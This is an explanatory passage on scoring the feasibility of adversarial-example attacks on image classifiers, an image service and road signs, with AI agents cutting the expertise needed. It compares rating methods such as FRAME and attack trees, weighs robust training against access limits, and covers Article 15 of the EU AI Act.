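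Now suppose an AI agent does all the work that required an expert, so a layman can run the attack. This is a generous assumption, since the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* failed on most real defences, although current ones are probably better. Each cell gives the points with an expert and then with an agent:

| Factor | Open model | Image service | Road sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 → 0 | 4 → 1 | 4 → 4 |
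| Expertise | 6 → 0 | 6 → 0 | 6 → 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Equipment | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 4 |
| Total | 7 → 0 | 14 → 5 | 21 → 15 |
| Attack potential required | Basic → Basic | Moderate → Basic | High → Moderate |

Knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment stay the same in every case. Time falls only for attacks where people spent it working at a computer. The road sign attack takes as long as before because someone still has to print the stickers and drive the car past them.

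The image service loses the most protection. Its operator could regain some by limiting trials so strictly that an attacker needs more than a month of access. The window of opportunity would then score 10 and elapsed time at least 10, for a total of at least 20 even with an agent. Limits on access therefore protect against agents much better than the difficulty of the attack does. An agent that could break into the company's network and steal the weights would bypass these limits, but that is a different attack and needs its own score.

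### How much the scores depend on the assessor

These totals are less exact than they look. An assessor who thought a proficient person could attack the image service would give it 11 points (Enhanced-Basic) instead of 14. Another might score knowledge as 0 for the road-sign attack, arguing that the attacker can learn enough by testing a borrowed car. The total would then be 18 (Moderate), which is closer to the moderate feasibility that Pavlitska and colleagues give sticker attacks. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against ISO/SAE 21434, point out that the standard does not specify exactly how to determine feasibility. An assessor should write down the reason for each score, and give a range if the total is near a cut-off.

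Asking several experts helps only partly. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) had eight experts compare the features of attacks in pairs. Their agreement was strong, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They considered access to the deployed model file the hardest thing for an attacker to get, and the resulting scores put label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump among the most severe because they require so little of the attacker. The scores are good evidence of what specialists believe, but the researchers did not compare them with real attacks.

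Adding up points also understates the difficulty of an attack that one factor makes impossible. The window of opportunity can score no more than 10, so an attack that needs access nobody can get could still be rated Enhanced-Basic if everything else about it were easy.

The most serious problem is that finding an attack takes far more effort than repeating it. Suppose the third attacker succeeds and posts the sticker design online. Another person then needs only an ordinary printer and a few minutes at a stop sign, which scores 1 for the window of opportunity and 0 for everything else, so the attack's total drops from 21 points to 1. It is better to give both scores, because the first indicates how hard the attack is to find and the second how easily others can repeat it.

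Published code can quickly have a similar effect. If someone released a working attack on the image service, a proficient programmer might adapt it within a week, and the total would fall from 14 to 8 even though the service had not changed. The operator should therefore date each score and redo it whenever relevant code or weights become public.

### Methods made for AI systems

Evaluators designed the attack potential rating for security products in general, so it doesn't include the number of queries an attack needs or how often the attack transfers to other models. Several groups have built rating methods specifically for AI.

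The simplest is the "technical ease" indicator in Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper published in January by a French cybersecurity centre and an AI association. It is the average of five ratings from 1 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy), rounded to a whole number. The entry for evasion concerns an attacker who knows neither the model's architecture nor its weights:

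| Criterion | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 2 | Several days to a week |
| Resources | 2 | Those of an organised group |
| Expertise | 1 | Very advanced or specific skills, or purpose-built tools |
| Knowledge | 1 | Complete knowledge of how the model fits into the system |
| Access | 3 | Open to the general public |

The average is 9/5 = 1.8, which rounds to 2, or Medium. The knowledge rating is odd, since an attacker without the architecture or weights does not have complete knowledge. Rounding also hides large changes. If an agent reduced the time to a day and removed the need for expertise, the average would rise to 12/5 = 2.4, which still rounds to Medium.

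Averaging the scores can hide a requirement that would stop most attackers. Tampering with the document database behind a chatbot requires administrator-level access, but it scores 3 on everything else, so its overall rating is High. The ratings are the judgement of a Campus Cyber and Hub France IA working group. The two organisations call this kind of analysis "purely subjective", tell readers to adapt it, and warn that the time ratings in particular will go out of date. The known evasion cases they list are experts' research exercises.

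Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, use more data. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about access, feedback from the model and the harm an attack could do. Software then calculates a risk for each type of attack:

risk = 10 × likelihood × impact (at most 10)

The likelihood combines digital and physical versions of the attack. For each version, the software multiplies the scores for the conditions the attack needs, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by a success rate from published research. Suppose this gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the digital version and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the physical one. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.44 × 0.9, or about 0.60. With an impact of 0.8, the risk is 4.8. Because the software multiplies the scores, a score of zero for a necessary condition makes the whole risk zero, which avoids the problem with adding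 points.

The printed formula for impact must contain an error, because its result falls as the harm gets worse, while Shapira and colleagues say it rises.

The language model ChatGPT-4o extracted the success rates from papers published since 2010. The researchers checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. The published rates probably also overstate what an attacker would achieve against an unfamiliar product, as the tests on commercial cars suggest.

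The researchers tried the method on six real systems, and three experts rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. But the experts had already seen the results they were rating, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with rankings made beforehand would be. The experts recommended adding a question about query volume to the questionnaire.

*FRAME* also seems to exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training. In one example, an attack has a risk of 6.0 and succeeds 30% of the time after such training, so the researchers reduce the risk to 6.0 × 0.3 = 1.8. But the 6.0 already includes a success rate. If that rate was 70%, replacing it with 30% would give a risk of about 2.6.

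An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top, and the branches below it are either alternative ways to reach the goal or steps that are all required. In the method for vehicles that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, a set of alternatives gets the feasibility rating of its easiest option, and a set of required steps gets the rating of its hardest step. The second rule ignores the added work of completing several steps, so five equally difficult steps get the same rating as one.

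*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2023) multiplies probabilities instead. Suppose a sticker attack fools the classifier on 80% of test pictures, and its code is available only as a research project, which gives it an ease-of-use weight of 0.7. If the attacker has a 0.1 chance of getting the model's details and a 0.1 chance of placing the stickers, the result is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0056. Adding the method to an attack library raises the weight to 0.9 and the result to 0.0072, a small increase compared with the effect of published code on the attack potential score.

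Yamaguchi measured the error rates on 50 pictures and chose the weights and the probabilities of the other steps, so the final probabilities are mainly useful for comparing defences on the same system. The tree also gives the minimum number of queries an attacker without the weights needs, which is 215 in the road-sign example.

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* covers physical attacks on self-driving cars reported between 2017 and 2023. It defines risk as the likelihood that people will use a type of attack in real life, because even an effective attack may put attackers off if it is hard to conceal, expensive or difficult. Flat printed images, flat patches and camouflage stickers ranked highest of eight categories. The ranking is plausible, as all three are cheap and easy to put up, but it is a prediction based on the properties of reported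 attacks, and only a record of real incidents could confirm it.

### The case for designing around the risk

A company can respond to a high risk rating by making the model robust or by changing the system around it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most applications have no immediate need for a robust model.

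They argue partly from a break-even calculation like the earlier one for adversarial training, but assume the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors are equally bad, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less accuracy than A × p, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, it can lose at most 0.95 points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. This leaves out the cost of training, which they put at 100 to over 1,000 times the normal amount, compared with roughly 10 times for standard adversarial training.

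They recommend cheaper changes to the system:

- Require a credit card or a security key before anyone can use the model.
- Add hand-written rules that are hard to get around.
- Retrain regularly, so that old attacks stop working.
- Have people check a random sample of predictions, which also limits how common attacks can be without anyone noticing.
- Look into customers whose use of the service doesn't fit their stated purpose.

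They also reviewed eight published attacks that others had presented as realistic. One used a printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition. An operator could counter this by cropping the picture, and the patch might draw attention to someone trying not to be recognised. They found robust models most useful after a data theft, or when a company ships the model to its users. In one such case, researchers studied an antivirus program and found text that made malicious files look harmless.

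Yamaguchi also found limiting queries more effective than adversarial training. On a system that classified shop items, adversarial training alone raised the estimated attack probability by half, because one query attack became more effective. A limit on queries cut it to about 1/37, and the two together cut it to 1/80. However, Yamaguchi assumed that the limit would completely stop any attack that needed more than 50 queries, and Square Attack often needs fewer. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA instead rate adversarial training as more effective than limiting queries.

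### The case against

The break-even point shifts if attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes. If they do ten times as much harm, the robust model in the example is worth having at an accuracy of 86.3%. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. In their table, they also class evasion without full knowledge of the model as "realistic", the category in which they consider a robust model an important defence.

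Random checks often miss rare attacks. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. If the checkers find none in that sample, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. By the earlier calculation, a rate of 0.3% is enough to justify even the 2017 version of adversarial training when attacks do 100 times as much harm as ordinary errors.

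Regular retraining is a weaker barrier than it seems, since attackers can train more surrogate models, and agents should make this easier. Some systems also have to take input from anyone, including people who put stickers on road signs or send email attachments.

The argument for starting with access is still strong for a service with accounts, especially since agents do not remove the limits on those accounts. It is much weaker for a model that the attacker can download or that takes input from a camera facing a public street. Robust training protects such a model only partly if the attacker can make changes that the training did not cover.

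### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The law limits this choice for some systems. Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, and the article explicitly names adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality.

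Article 15 does not require a minimum robust accuracy or adversarial training. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so limits on access could count towards compliance if the provider can show that they work. A dated effort score with reasons would be useful evidence for this, but a provider would probably still have to take some measures even if the estimated likelihood of an attack were low.

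Many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification are high-risk, as are safety components of some regulated products. None of the three cases above falls under Article 15 automatically. An open model's status depends on its use, ordinary picture moderation is not on the high-risk list, and cars come under separate vehicle rules that must take the Act's requirements into account.

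The Act as passed in 2024 applied Article 15 from 2 August 2026 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to those in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current text of the Act for their date.
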